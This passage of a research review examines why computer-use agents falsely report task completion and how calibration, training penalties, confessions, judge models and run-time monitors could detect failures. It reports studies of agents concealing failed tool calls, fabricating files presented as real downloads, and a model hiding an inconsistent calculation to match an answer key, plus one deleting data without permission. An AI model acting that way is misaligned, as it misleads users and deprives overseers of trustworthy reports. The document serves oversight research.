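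### Stated confidence on web tasks

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested agents' stated confidence over whole tasks, including some on websites. In WebShop, agents find and buy a product in a simulated shop, and REAL uses simulations of 11 real websites. At every step, the agent stated how confident it was that its action moved the task forward, and Matsnev used the last step's number to predict whether the whole task had succeeded.

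The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 with three prompts:

| What the agent had to state | WebShop ECE | WebShop AUROC | REAL ECE | REAL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each action | 0.484 | 0.861 | 0.521 | 0.424 |
| The same, with its earlier answers in view | 0.256 | 0.811 | 0.520 | 0.705 |
| Also how unclear the request was | 0.447 | 0.902 | 0.610 | 0.733 |

On WebShop, GPT-5.1 resembled Agent B. It greatly overstated its chances, but its stated probabilities ranked the runs well, so a correction could make them useful. On REAL, the simplest prompt gave a ranking slightly worse than chance. These AUROC values are rough, though. The published success rates on REAL aren't whole percentages, which implies fewer than the intended 100 runs per prompt.

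Part of the calibration error may come from what the agent is asked. An agent can be 90% sure that its next click is a sensible step and still think the task will probably fail. Treating that 90% as a forecast for the task makes the agent look overconfident even if its answer was reasonable.

The third prompt separates two reasons for doubt. An agent might be unsure which of several similar shirts to buy, or the user might never have given a size, in which case the agent should ask. When Matsnev removed details from half of the WebShop instructions, GPT-5.1 with this prompt asked for clarification on only 10.5% of the incomplete ones, while GLM-4.7 did so on 82.9%.

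Asking an agent for more confidence estimates may also make it worse at the task. GPT-5.1's success rate on REAL was 32.1% with the simplest prompt and 19.2% with the third prompt. Matsnev attributes the drop to the model reasoning about uncertainty instead of the task, but with so few runs, it could also be due to chance.

### Why click confidence does not add up to task confidence

The obvious way to combine step confidences is to multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct only if errors are independent. If a task takes 20 clicks and each has a 98% chance of being correct, the product is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

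Lin and colleagues show how dependence breaks the calculation. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance of success is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0%. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the general formula is

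$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Computer-use agents are likely to make correlated errors, since a model that misreads a menu once will probably misread it again. If each of 20 clicks has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on how the errors are correlated.

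The probability that every step succeeds is exactly the product of each step's probability of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. An agent's general accuracy at clicking doesn't provide these conditional probabilities.

The probability that every click is correct, even when calculated exactly, differs from the probability that the task succeeds. An agent can miss a button, notice and click again, and still complete the task. It can also click every target correctly and fail because its plan was wrong or the site never stored the submitted request. In the 20-click example, if the agent corrected half of its misses and errors were independent, the chance of finishing the clicks with no uncorrected miss would rise from 67% to 82%. If the plan were also wrong in a quarter of runs, the chance of completing the task would fall to about 61%.

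A product of confidences can appear to predict failure only because it shrinks as a run gets longer. Matsnev tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, where failed runs are usually longer. With the simplest prompt, the product of GPT-5.1's confidences had an AUROC of 0.909. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.916, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 0.957. The effect was weaker on WebShop, and on REAL none of the three scores did much better than chance.

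Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product to adjust for length, but the reported results don't fit it. The adjusted score for random numbers would be about 0.4, whereas the reported Brier score of 0.557 implies scores close to 0. The test therefore seems to have used the plain product, which depends much more on length.

The length of a run can be a useful warning sign of failure, and the harness can count steps without asking the agent. A confidence method therefore has to predict failure better than a step count does to show that the agent's stated probabilities add information.

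### Estimates from the whole run

A developer can train a small statistical model on complete runs with known outcomes instead of multiplying step confidences. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, did this with 48 features of the probabilities a language model assigned to its own tokens, such as how those probabilities changed between steps. They tested the method mainly on question answering and reasoning.

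| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trained model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the hardest of these tests, calibration became nearly perfect while discrimination barely improved. A user would have learned that most answers were wrong, but little about which ones were right.

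Other evidence may separate successful runs from failed ones better than stated confidence does. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates the chance of success from similar past runs. On AppWorld, a test in simulated everyday apps where failed runs show no obvious errors, its method reached an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal states of three small open models to predict success on command-line, database and Python tasks, and their predictions were better than those of methods based on the models' output. But none of these three studies tested agents that work through a screen.

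### Whole tasks on a screen

Researchers have rarely measured whether stated confidence matches actual success on whole screen-based tasks, and almost never with current frontier models. ARGUS covers single clicks. Matsnev's web tests used GPT-5.1 and four open models, with confidence in an action as a proxy for confidence in the task. None of the studies above shows whether a current frontier model that reports an 80% chance of having completed a desktop task has actually completed it 80% of the time.

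Success rates are much better documented. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), frontier agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, while the best set-up it cites completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Studies of completion claims, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, measure how often agents wrongly say "done". But a yes-or-no claim doesn't show how confident the agent was, so a "done" from DeepSeek would look the same at 60% confidence as at 99%.

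The missing experiment would be fairly simple. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses a suitable design for command-line tasks. Before each task, it asks a model five times for its chance of success, then compares the average answer with the results of repeated attempts. A study of computer-use agents could do the same and also ask after each run, when the agent has seen the final screen.

A test of calibration would need to include both easy and hard tasks, because calibration on one set may not carry over to another. An agent that always states 90% confidence would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on tasks where it succeeds 85% of the time, but 0.69 on tasks where it succeeds 20.6% of the time.

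## Why agents do not report failure, and what training changes

An agent that claims success after a failed run may believe it succeeded, may have seen signs of failure without taking them into account, or may have recognised the failure and hidden it. The closing message can be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better evidence of the outcome can correct a false belief, but an agent that hides a failure it has recognised needs an incentive to report it.

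### Three explanations for a false "done"

| Explanation | Shoe example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The shop showed "Return submitted" and the agent never opened the order | The reasoning contains no doubt, and the report changes once the agent sees the order |
| Unused warning signs | The form showed an error, the agent moved on, and its message omits the error | The agent noted the error earlier and mentions it if asked to list problems |
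| Concealment | The agent concluded that the return had failed, then wrote that it had gone through | The agent still registers the failure as it writes, and reports it when a false claim gains nothing |

A model conceals a failure in this sense if it represents the failure internally while writing a message that denies it, even without a human motive such as fear of blame.

Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is incomplete. A model can detect a problem without writing about it, or write about one that it later considers solved. Researchers can learn more from experiments that show the agent the missing evidence, ask it to list any problems, or change what it gains from a false claim. If the agent lists the problems when asked, it had the information, which counts against the explanation that it falsely believed it had succeeded. But an agent that was hiding a failure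 might also admit it when asked. To distinguish hiding a failure from not using the warning signs, researchers need to change the incentive while keeping the evidence the same.

Studies of screen-based agents have not done this. In the forged return on BreakingWeb, the agent stopped before opening any page that would have revealed the failure, so the simplest explanation is that it falsely believed it had succeeded. Kumar and colleagues found difficulty recorded in failed OSWorld runs, which suggests that the agents had warning signs they didn't use, but it doesn't show what the model recognized when it called "done".

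### Broken tools and made-up files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which the agent had clear evidence of failure. They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and put an obstacle in each. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, which also judged all the answers. The agents used file and search tools through Python code instead of operating a screen.

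| Obstacle | What counted as unreported | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Giving a definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Answering from the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
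| There is no download tool | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that the download failed | 58.4% | 0% to 82.5% |

The last average comes from the models' individual rates, which don't match the published average of 60.7%.

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in about 22% of runs without a download tool and about 45% of runs in which the file didn't exist. An agent counted as honest if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic.

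GPT-5 reported every failed download when the file didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific work against deception. But it didn't report 72.5% of the failed downloads when the file existed and the tool was missing. If the training explains the good result, its effect didn't carry over to a closely related situation.

The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models. The table shows the share of runs with an unreported failure before and after each change.

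| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Remove the task that follows the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Remove hints about the file's contents | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Prohibit guessing and require the agent to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

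The answer format's effect fits the earlier finding that a closed format can leave no way to indicate that an answer is missing. The explicit instruction to report problems was about as effective, but agents still did not report between a quarter and a half of the failures.

These results make it unlikely that the agent in many of the runs falsely believed it had read the file. An agent with that belief would have had no failure to report, whatever its instructions. The logs also support this conclusion. In one run, the agent searched for the dose of a medicine, printed "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

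The study can't show whether agents concealed failures or just didn't act on the warning signs, even though its title refers to deception. Guo and colleagues define upward deception as a final report that indicates success when the run does not, regardless of intent. They suggest that training favours answers that look complete, and that a tool error is only a short line of text that the agent can treat as a minor glitch. These causes are closer to missed warnings than to concealment. Writing a fake file and then analysing it looks more like concealment, but a model could also do this by continuing its plan with a placeholder and not labelling it. A better test would keep the broken tool and vary whether the agent expects the user to read the log.

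### What the developers' system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the company's tests of the model. One measure, "false completion claims", covers calling a task complete, successful or verified when it isn't. An investigator model ran about 3,200 sessions with each tested model, some on a working Linux desktop in an isolated sandbox, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Opus 5 misled users about as often as, or less often than, three other recent Claude models, and it was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work.

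These scores can't be converted into claim precision because they average severity ratings across scenarios chosen to provoke many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A model can improve on its predecessors and still often overclaim on demanding work, as Opus 5 did in the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues.

The card's individual examples reveal more about causes. Anthropic used a model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, and the clearest problem was confident answers that the reasoning of the model being trained didn't support. In a puzzle about folding a cube, that model wrote in its private reasoning that it would "go with B" without a clearer picture. It then claimed in its answer that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had never done that analysis.

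Another case is strong evidence of concealment. Opus 5 had to calculate a company's working capital in a multiple-choice question and got 3,300, which wasn't an option. It guessed which option the answer key marked as correct and presented its calculation as leading to 3,600. In its reasoning, it noted that showing one of the totals would expose the inconsistency, and decided to leave that total out. Anthropic found cases at least this serious in less than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored. That is a share of all monitored responses, not just failed ones, so it doesn't show how often the model conceals a failure.

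Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, which translates that activity into short descriptions. When an early version of Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model registered them as fabricated. In a different run, the model deleted data without permission, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved. The method can therefore point to either concealment or a false belief. But the investigators applied it mostly to transcripts that other checks had flagged, so the results don't show how often either occurs, and the descriptions could be wrong.

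Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 5, so the July findings may not apply to it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, reports a broader measure. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't break the flags down by type, so it doesn't show how much Astra improved on false claims of completed work.

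### Why claiming success can pay

Training can teach an agent to make false claims even without any examples of lying. Suppose an agent has finished a run and, given everything it has seen, has a probability $p$ of having succeeded. The grader gives 1 point if the task succeeded and the agent reports success, and 0 otherwise.

1. If the agent claims success, its expected score is $p$.
2. If it reports "failed" or "could not verify", it scores 0.
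3. Since $p$ can't be negative, claiming success is never worse, and it is better whenever the agent has any chance of having succeeded.
4. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a higher score.
5. Training therefore favours claiming success, however small $p$ is.

The second step holds for a benchmark such as WebArena-Verified, where the reported status has to match the expected one. But if the grader checks only the final state, the expected score is $p$ whatever the agent reports. Training then neither favours nor discourages false claims, so whether the agent makes them depends on the model's existing habits.

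Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about question answering in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen it can't work it out.

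The pretraining argument mostly doesn't apply to computer use. The model did not have to memorise whether a shop has registered a return, and the agent can often look it up. The scoring argument still applies to the agent's last decision, but it changes in two ways when a task has many steps.

First, the agent can improve its chance of success before it reports. Suppose $p$ is 0.70 and a check always shows whether the task succeeded. If the agent can repair half of the failures it finds, checking raises its expected score to 0.85, so checking is rewarded even under a simple success score. If it has no steps left for repairs, its expected score stays at 0.70. The check would still let it give the user an honest report, but the grader gives no credit for that.

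Second, the agent receives a single score after perhaps 50 actions, and the training method has to divide the credit among them. Runs that end in "done" are likely to succeed more often than runs that hit the step limit, so training may make the agent more likely to report "done" in general. Training gets little information about whether "done" was justified in a particular run.

Training incentives could lead agents to overclaim, but this doesn't prove that existing agents learned to overclaim this way. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same agent, one under a scoring rule that penalises false claims of success and one under a rule that doesn't, and compare their claims on the same tasks.

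### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, "could not verify" earns 0 and a false claim loses $\lambda$ points. Claiming success pays when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose the same kind of rule for question answering. The instructions would give the model a confidence threshold $t$, and the model would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer.

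As an example, take 100 runs. In 60 of them the agent has a 95% chance of having succeeded, in 30 it has a 70% chance, and in 10 it has a 20% chance. On average, 80 runs succeed. If the agent knows these probabilities, the best policy changes with the penalty:

| Penalty for a false claim | Claim success above | Claims | False claims | Claim precision | Successes left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
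| 0 | 0% | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 12 | 87% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 60 | 3 | 95% | 23 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | None | 80 |

If the penalty is above 19, the agent should never claim success, because even its best runs fall below the threshold. Every run would then end in the same uninformative warning.

The right penalty depends on how much a mistake harms the user. In the shoe example, compared with "could not verify", a true claim saves the user 2 minutes and a false one wastes 58, so the penalty should be 58/2 = 29. An agent whose $p$ is no higher than 95% should not say "done" to this user until it has opened the order page and raised $p$. A large penalty is therefore useful only if the agent can collect better evidence.

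Early in training, a large penalty may also teach an agent to stop claiming success before it learns to recognise success, which leaves it few claims to learn from. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and can't yet tell its good runs from its bad ones. With a penalty of 4, always claiming success would earn an average of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 4 = -2.5$ points, while never claiming it would earn 0.

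Rewarding honest reports of failure can train an agent to give up on hard tasks without trying. Suppose success earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0.4, and the agent has a 30% chance of success but can't tell afterwards whether it succeeded. Trying and then claiming success earns an average of 0.3 points even without a penalty for false claims, so the agent does better by giving up immediately and admitting it. An agent that can recognise its failures does better by trying, because reporting the result truthfully earns it an average of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ points.

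### When the grader makes mistakes

Penalising false success also requires a grader that can detect it. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* trained screen-based agents with a grader that was given only the instruction and the final screenshot. The grader, a vision-language model, sometimes passed failed runs and rejected successful ones. The paper describes false passes as particularly harmful because they reward whatever the agent did in a failed run, while false rejections mainly slow learning.

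Let $e_-$ be the share of failures that the grader passes and $e_+$ the share of successes that it rejects. The paper corrects the grader's verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, with the formula

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

If the grader passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the reward changes to about 1.14 points for a pass and about −0.29 for a rejection. Failed runs then average 0 points and successful runs average 1.

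The researchers estimated the error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes, then trained a version of UI-TARS for each operating system. The table shows UI-TARS's success rates.

| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected grader | Corrected grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |

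Even the uncorrected grader helped, because it passed successful runs more often than failed ones. It is harder to explain why the correction helped as much as it did. Within one operating system, the correction only shifts and rescales all rewards, which the paper acknowledges does not affect this training method in expectation. The paper reports a single success rate for each set-up, so some of the gain could come from variation between training runs.

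The correction also assumes that all failures are equally likely to fool the grader, but some final screens are more convincing. Suppose the grader passes 60% of failures that end on a "Saved" banner and 5% of those that end on an error page. With the correction above, failed runs would average 0.57 points if they ended on the banner and −0.21 if they ended on the error page. Training would then teach the agent to finish on a screen that looks successful. The paper lists superficial visual cues as a weakness of such graders and notes that error rates may shift as the agent learns.

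This would encourage false success even though the grader never reads the closing message. An agent that learns to end on reassuring screens gives both the grader and itself misleading evidence, so it may sincerely report that the task is done. The experiments measured only task success, so they don't show whether the agents' reports became more or less accurate.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

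A developer can reward an agent for stating an accurate probability of success instead of a yes-or-no claim. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with agents in text environments. At every step, the agent stated its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, the agent received a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$ for each step, where $Y$ was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

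The agent earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79 and stating 90% earns 0.43. Unlike a penalty for false claims, this reward gives the agent no reason to be more cautious than its evidence justifies.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld's household tasks. The agent attempted each training task six times so that its attempts could be compared. The table gives the range across four versions of the reward, each with an added term affecting how widely the confidence values spread.

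| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Expected calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| AUROC across all tasks, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

Calibration improved greatly, but largely because the agent learned that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7%, like Agent A in the earlier example, would have had almost no calibration error.

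The improvement in AUROC across all tasks shows that the agent also got better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Before training, it reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task in a 64-task check. Afterwards, its confidence at the first step partly predicted which tasks it would fail. Training that rewarded only the correct format had little effect, so the improvement came from the confidence reward.

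But the agent didn't become measurably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Hathidara compared the same tasks before and after training and found this ability slightly lower with all four rewards, but each comparison covered only 7 to 13 tasks and none of the differences was clear. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved this ability in the first few steps of an attempt, but not over the whole attempt.

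This limits the method's use in a closing report. A harness could use the early estimates to pass difficult tasks to a person before the agent starts, but a user reading "done" needs to know whether that run went wrong, and can't determine this from the task's general difficulty. Each version of the reward also had only one training run, and none of the experiments involved a screen.

### Confessions

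OpenAI has tried separating the reward for an honest report from the reward for the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession is supposed to explain how far the model followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores it only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

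The separation lets an agent admit a failure without lowering its task score, and it avoids rewarding the agent for giving up, because failing on purpose doesn't raise that score. The method relies on the assumption that telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing a cover story that fools the grader, so a grader that makes mistakes could weaken the method.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations designed to make it hallucinate, break instructions or misbehave in other ways. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The description implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the model may have confessed to less than 95.6% of its misbehaviour. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of that misbehaviour unconfessed. They describe the improvement from training as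 modest, because the model often confessed honestly without it.

Confessions can help with warning signs that an agent noticed but left out of its report, and perhaps with concealment, but they can't correct a sincere false belief. An agent that trusted a forged "Saved" message won't know there is a failure to confess unless it reopens the record.

For computer use, the harness would also have to show the confession to the user. Otherwise, the agent could tell the user that the return was submitted and admit only in a separate log that it never saw the order page. The published tests didn't cover whole tasks on a screen, so it is unknown how often a confession would expose a false claim of success in such tasks.

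## Checks made by something other than the agent

An agent can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, but an outside check can detect one if it has evidence the agent lacked. The check may be a program that tests the final state, a model that judges a recording of the run, or a monitor that tracks the agent's behaviour during the run.

| Check | What it can read | What it misses | When it is available outside a benchmark |
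|---|---|---|---|
| State test | Files, databases and settings after the run | Anything its author didn't write a condition for | When someone has written a test for the task and the test can reach the record |
| Judge model | Screenshots, and sometimes the agent's actions and reasoning | Results that never appeared on the screen | Whenever the harness saves the run |
| Run-time monitor | Timing, repetition, reasoning text and screen changes | Short runs that go wrong without visible trouble | After calibration on past runs with confirmed success |

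A state test gives the most direct evidence. Outside a benchmark, the harness can more easily test a file on the user's own computer than a shop's records.

### Judging the last screenshot

In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) tested a vision-language model as a judge, giving it only the instruction and the final screenshot. With such a judge, nobody has to write a script for each task, and a small change to the interface can break such scripts.

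One study used 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, 1,260 in all. The tasks ranged from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result. Three agents attempted the tasks, and five models judged whether the agents had succeeded. The judges' accuracy against human labels ranged from 52%, little better than chance, to 73%.

When a judge decided that a task wasn't done, the agent received the judge's explanation and continued from the current screen. A single retry raised success rates by a relative 27% on average, so an agent that had succeeded on 40% of tasks would reach about 51%. Sumyk and Kosovan don't report comparing this with a retry that left out the explanation, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

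A judge that is often wrong can still be useful for triggering retries, because an unnecessary retry often only wastes time. It is much less suitable for telling a user that a payment went through.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, tested the same five judges on three benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own outcome checks as the reference.

| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
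|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

The judges' high accuracy on macOSWorld may largely reflect how often agents fail there. In the reinforcement-learning experiment described in the previous section, UI-TARS initially succeeded on only 8.4% of macOSWorld tasks. On runs like those, a judge that always answered "not done" would be right about 92% of the time. *CUAAudit* doesn't report how many of its runs succeeded, so readers can't tell whether this explains the judges' accuracy.

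The judges' stated confidence looks surprisingly good. On OSWorld, 23% of GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong, yet its Brier score was only 0.074. If it answered "done" whenever its stated probability was above 50%, each wrong verdict had a squared error of at least 0.25, and the wrong verdicts alone contributed at least 0.058 to the score. That is most of the total, so GPT-4o must have stated a probability close to 50% nearly every time it was wrong. A harness could pass verdicts near 50% to a person, but the result needs replication.

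The judges also disagreed with one another. Sumyk and Kosovan measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was between 0.66 and 0.76 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and mostly lower for other pairs. One reason for the disagreement is that a single screenshot often doesn't show whether a task succeeded, so each judge has to infer the rest. Disagreement can therefore signal that the harness should collect more evidence. All five judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

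### Judging the whole run

The Universal Verifier, built by Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, uses the agent's actions and all its screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes how it works:

1. A model writes a list of scoring criteria from the instruction alone. In earlier versions, the model wrote and scored the criteria together, and it tailored them to what the agent had done.
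2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's text alone, then again with the screenshots. A difference between the two can expose an invented claim, and the screenshots take precedence.
4. It looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an item in the basket when the task was only to compare delivery times.
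5. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, and a score of at least 80% counts as a sound process. The outcome is a yes or no.

Agents often follow a sound process without achieving the outcome the user wanted. On one set of web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 followed a sound process in 63.5% of runs but achieved the outcome in only 39.9%, so at least 23.6% of runs had a sound process but not the outcome.

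The paper compares the verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, running on the same model, GPT-5.2. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106.

| Judge | Failures passed, Microsoft labels | Successes rejected, Microsoft labels | Failures passed, Browserbase labels | Successes rejected, Browserbase labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
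| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |

The Universal Verifier seldom passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones. If a harness relied on it, many users would have to check work that was already finished. That is usually a smaller problem than reporting a failed task as done.

The Browserbase figures look better than they would with independent labels. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The table uses these later labels. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had originally labeled successful.

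The published rates imply that the verifier passed 15 of the 106 runs, and that the annotators labelled 11 of those 15 as successful both before and after they saw its reasoning. The total number of runs they labelled as successful fell from 29 to 17. Agreement between the verifier and the annotators rose from a κ of 0.39 to 0.63 because the annotators changed some of their labels to match the verifier's verdicts.

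Before seeing the verifier's verdicts, two annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. This weakens the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

Many of the changed labels may still be correct. Of 34 individual outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, matching the verifier's verdict. One annotator had accepted the used Porsche that an agent chose as the cheapest, although a cheaper one was visible in the results. In another run, the same annotator had credited an agent with finding services that did not appear on any of the pages. But a detailed explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Showing some annotators deliberately false verdicts would help measure that effect.

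Such a thorough review also takes time and money. Reviewing a typical run with 47 screenshots required 65 model calls, so a developer might reserve the review for tasks where a mistake would be serious.

### Reading files and databases after the run

If the agent never opened the order page, a judge that reviews only the recording can't confirm that the return exists. *VeriCUA* gives the judge tools to inspect the machine after the run. The judge can take a new screenshot, read a saved file or query an application's database, and it chooses each check based on which requirements are still unsettled.

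In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, the agent's own account can't establish that a requirement was met. In tests with access to the machine, the verifier needs one supporting observation from stored data to mark a requirement as met and two separate pieces of contrary evidence to mark it as unmet. It abstains if the evidence doesn't establish whether the task was completed.

The paper compares this approach with a judge model and with a test program that a model writes for each task. The table shows how many failed runs each method marked as successful.

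| Test environment | Judge model | Generated program | *VeriCUA* | Runs *VeriCUA* decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

A state test can be unreliable even when it reads the real state. Some of the generated programs looked in the wrong place because the model wrote them without first finding out where the application stores its data. *VeriCUA* inspects the application first. Across the three environments, it rejected about 80% of false completion reports.

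Part of its advantage comes from abstaining, since it can't pass a failed run when it abstains. On OSWorld it also passed fewer of the successful runs than the generated programs did, 71.3% compared with 78.1%. Abstaining is still better than guessing if the harness reports "could not verify" to the user.

The method depends on access that ordinary users may not have or want to give. On AndroidWorld, the verifier had full administrative access to a simulated phone and worked on a saved copy of its final state. A company could offer the same access on virtual machines it runs for its agents, but this wouldn't include the database of a shop, airline or bank that the agent had visited.

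### How CURA's alarm works

The alarm from Kumar and colleagues, CURA, is a monitor that tries to detect failure before the run ends. It uses information the harness already records and makes no calls to a language model. At each step it combines six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contained phrases such as "different approach" or "not working"
- how unusual the step was in duration, amount of text and screen change, compared with similar steps in successful runs
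- how much the next screen differed from a prediction learned from successful runs
- how many tokens the agent produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over different screens
- whether it was still reaching new screens

The software puts the signals on a common scale and adds them to give a step score $S_t$, which is higher when the step looks riskier. It then updates a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

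One odd step therefore has little effect on the total, but repeated trouble adds up. If every step scores 2, the total rises by 1.5 each time. A run of ordinary steps brings it back towards zero but never below, so a smooth start doesn't offset later trouble.

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to build the signals. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it as long as a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of successful runs would set off the alarm. This gave a threshold of 16.97. If every step scored 2, the alarm would sound at the twelfth step.

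The procedure needs no examples of failure, but something other than the agent has to confirm the successes. About one in five of this agent's completion claims was false, so a developer who used the claims as labels would calibrate the alarm partly on failed runs.

### What the alarm caught

The alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), at a median of 31 steps before the run ended. It also sounded in 19 of the 290 successful runs (6.6%), so it was about 6.5 times as likely to sound in a failed run as in a successful one. The agent's claim of success was only 1.02 times as likely in a successful run as in a failed one.

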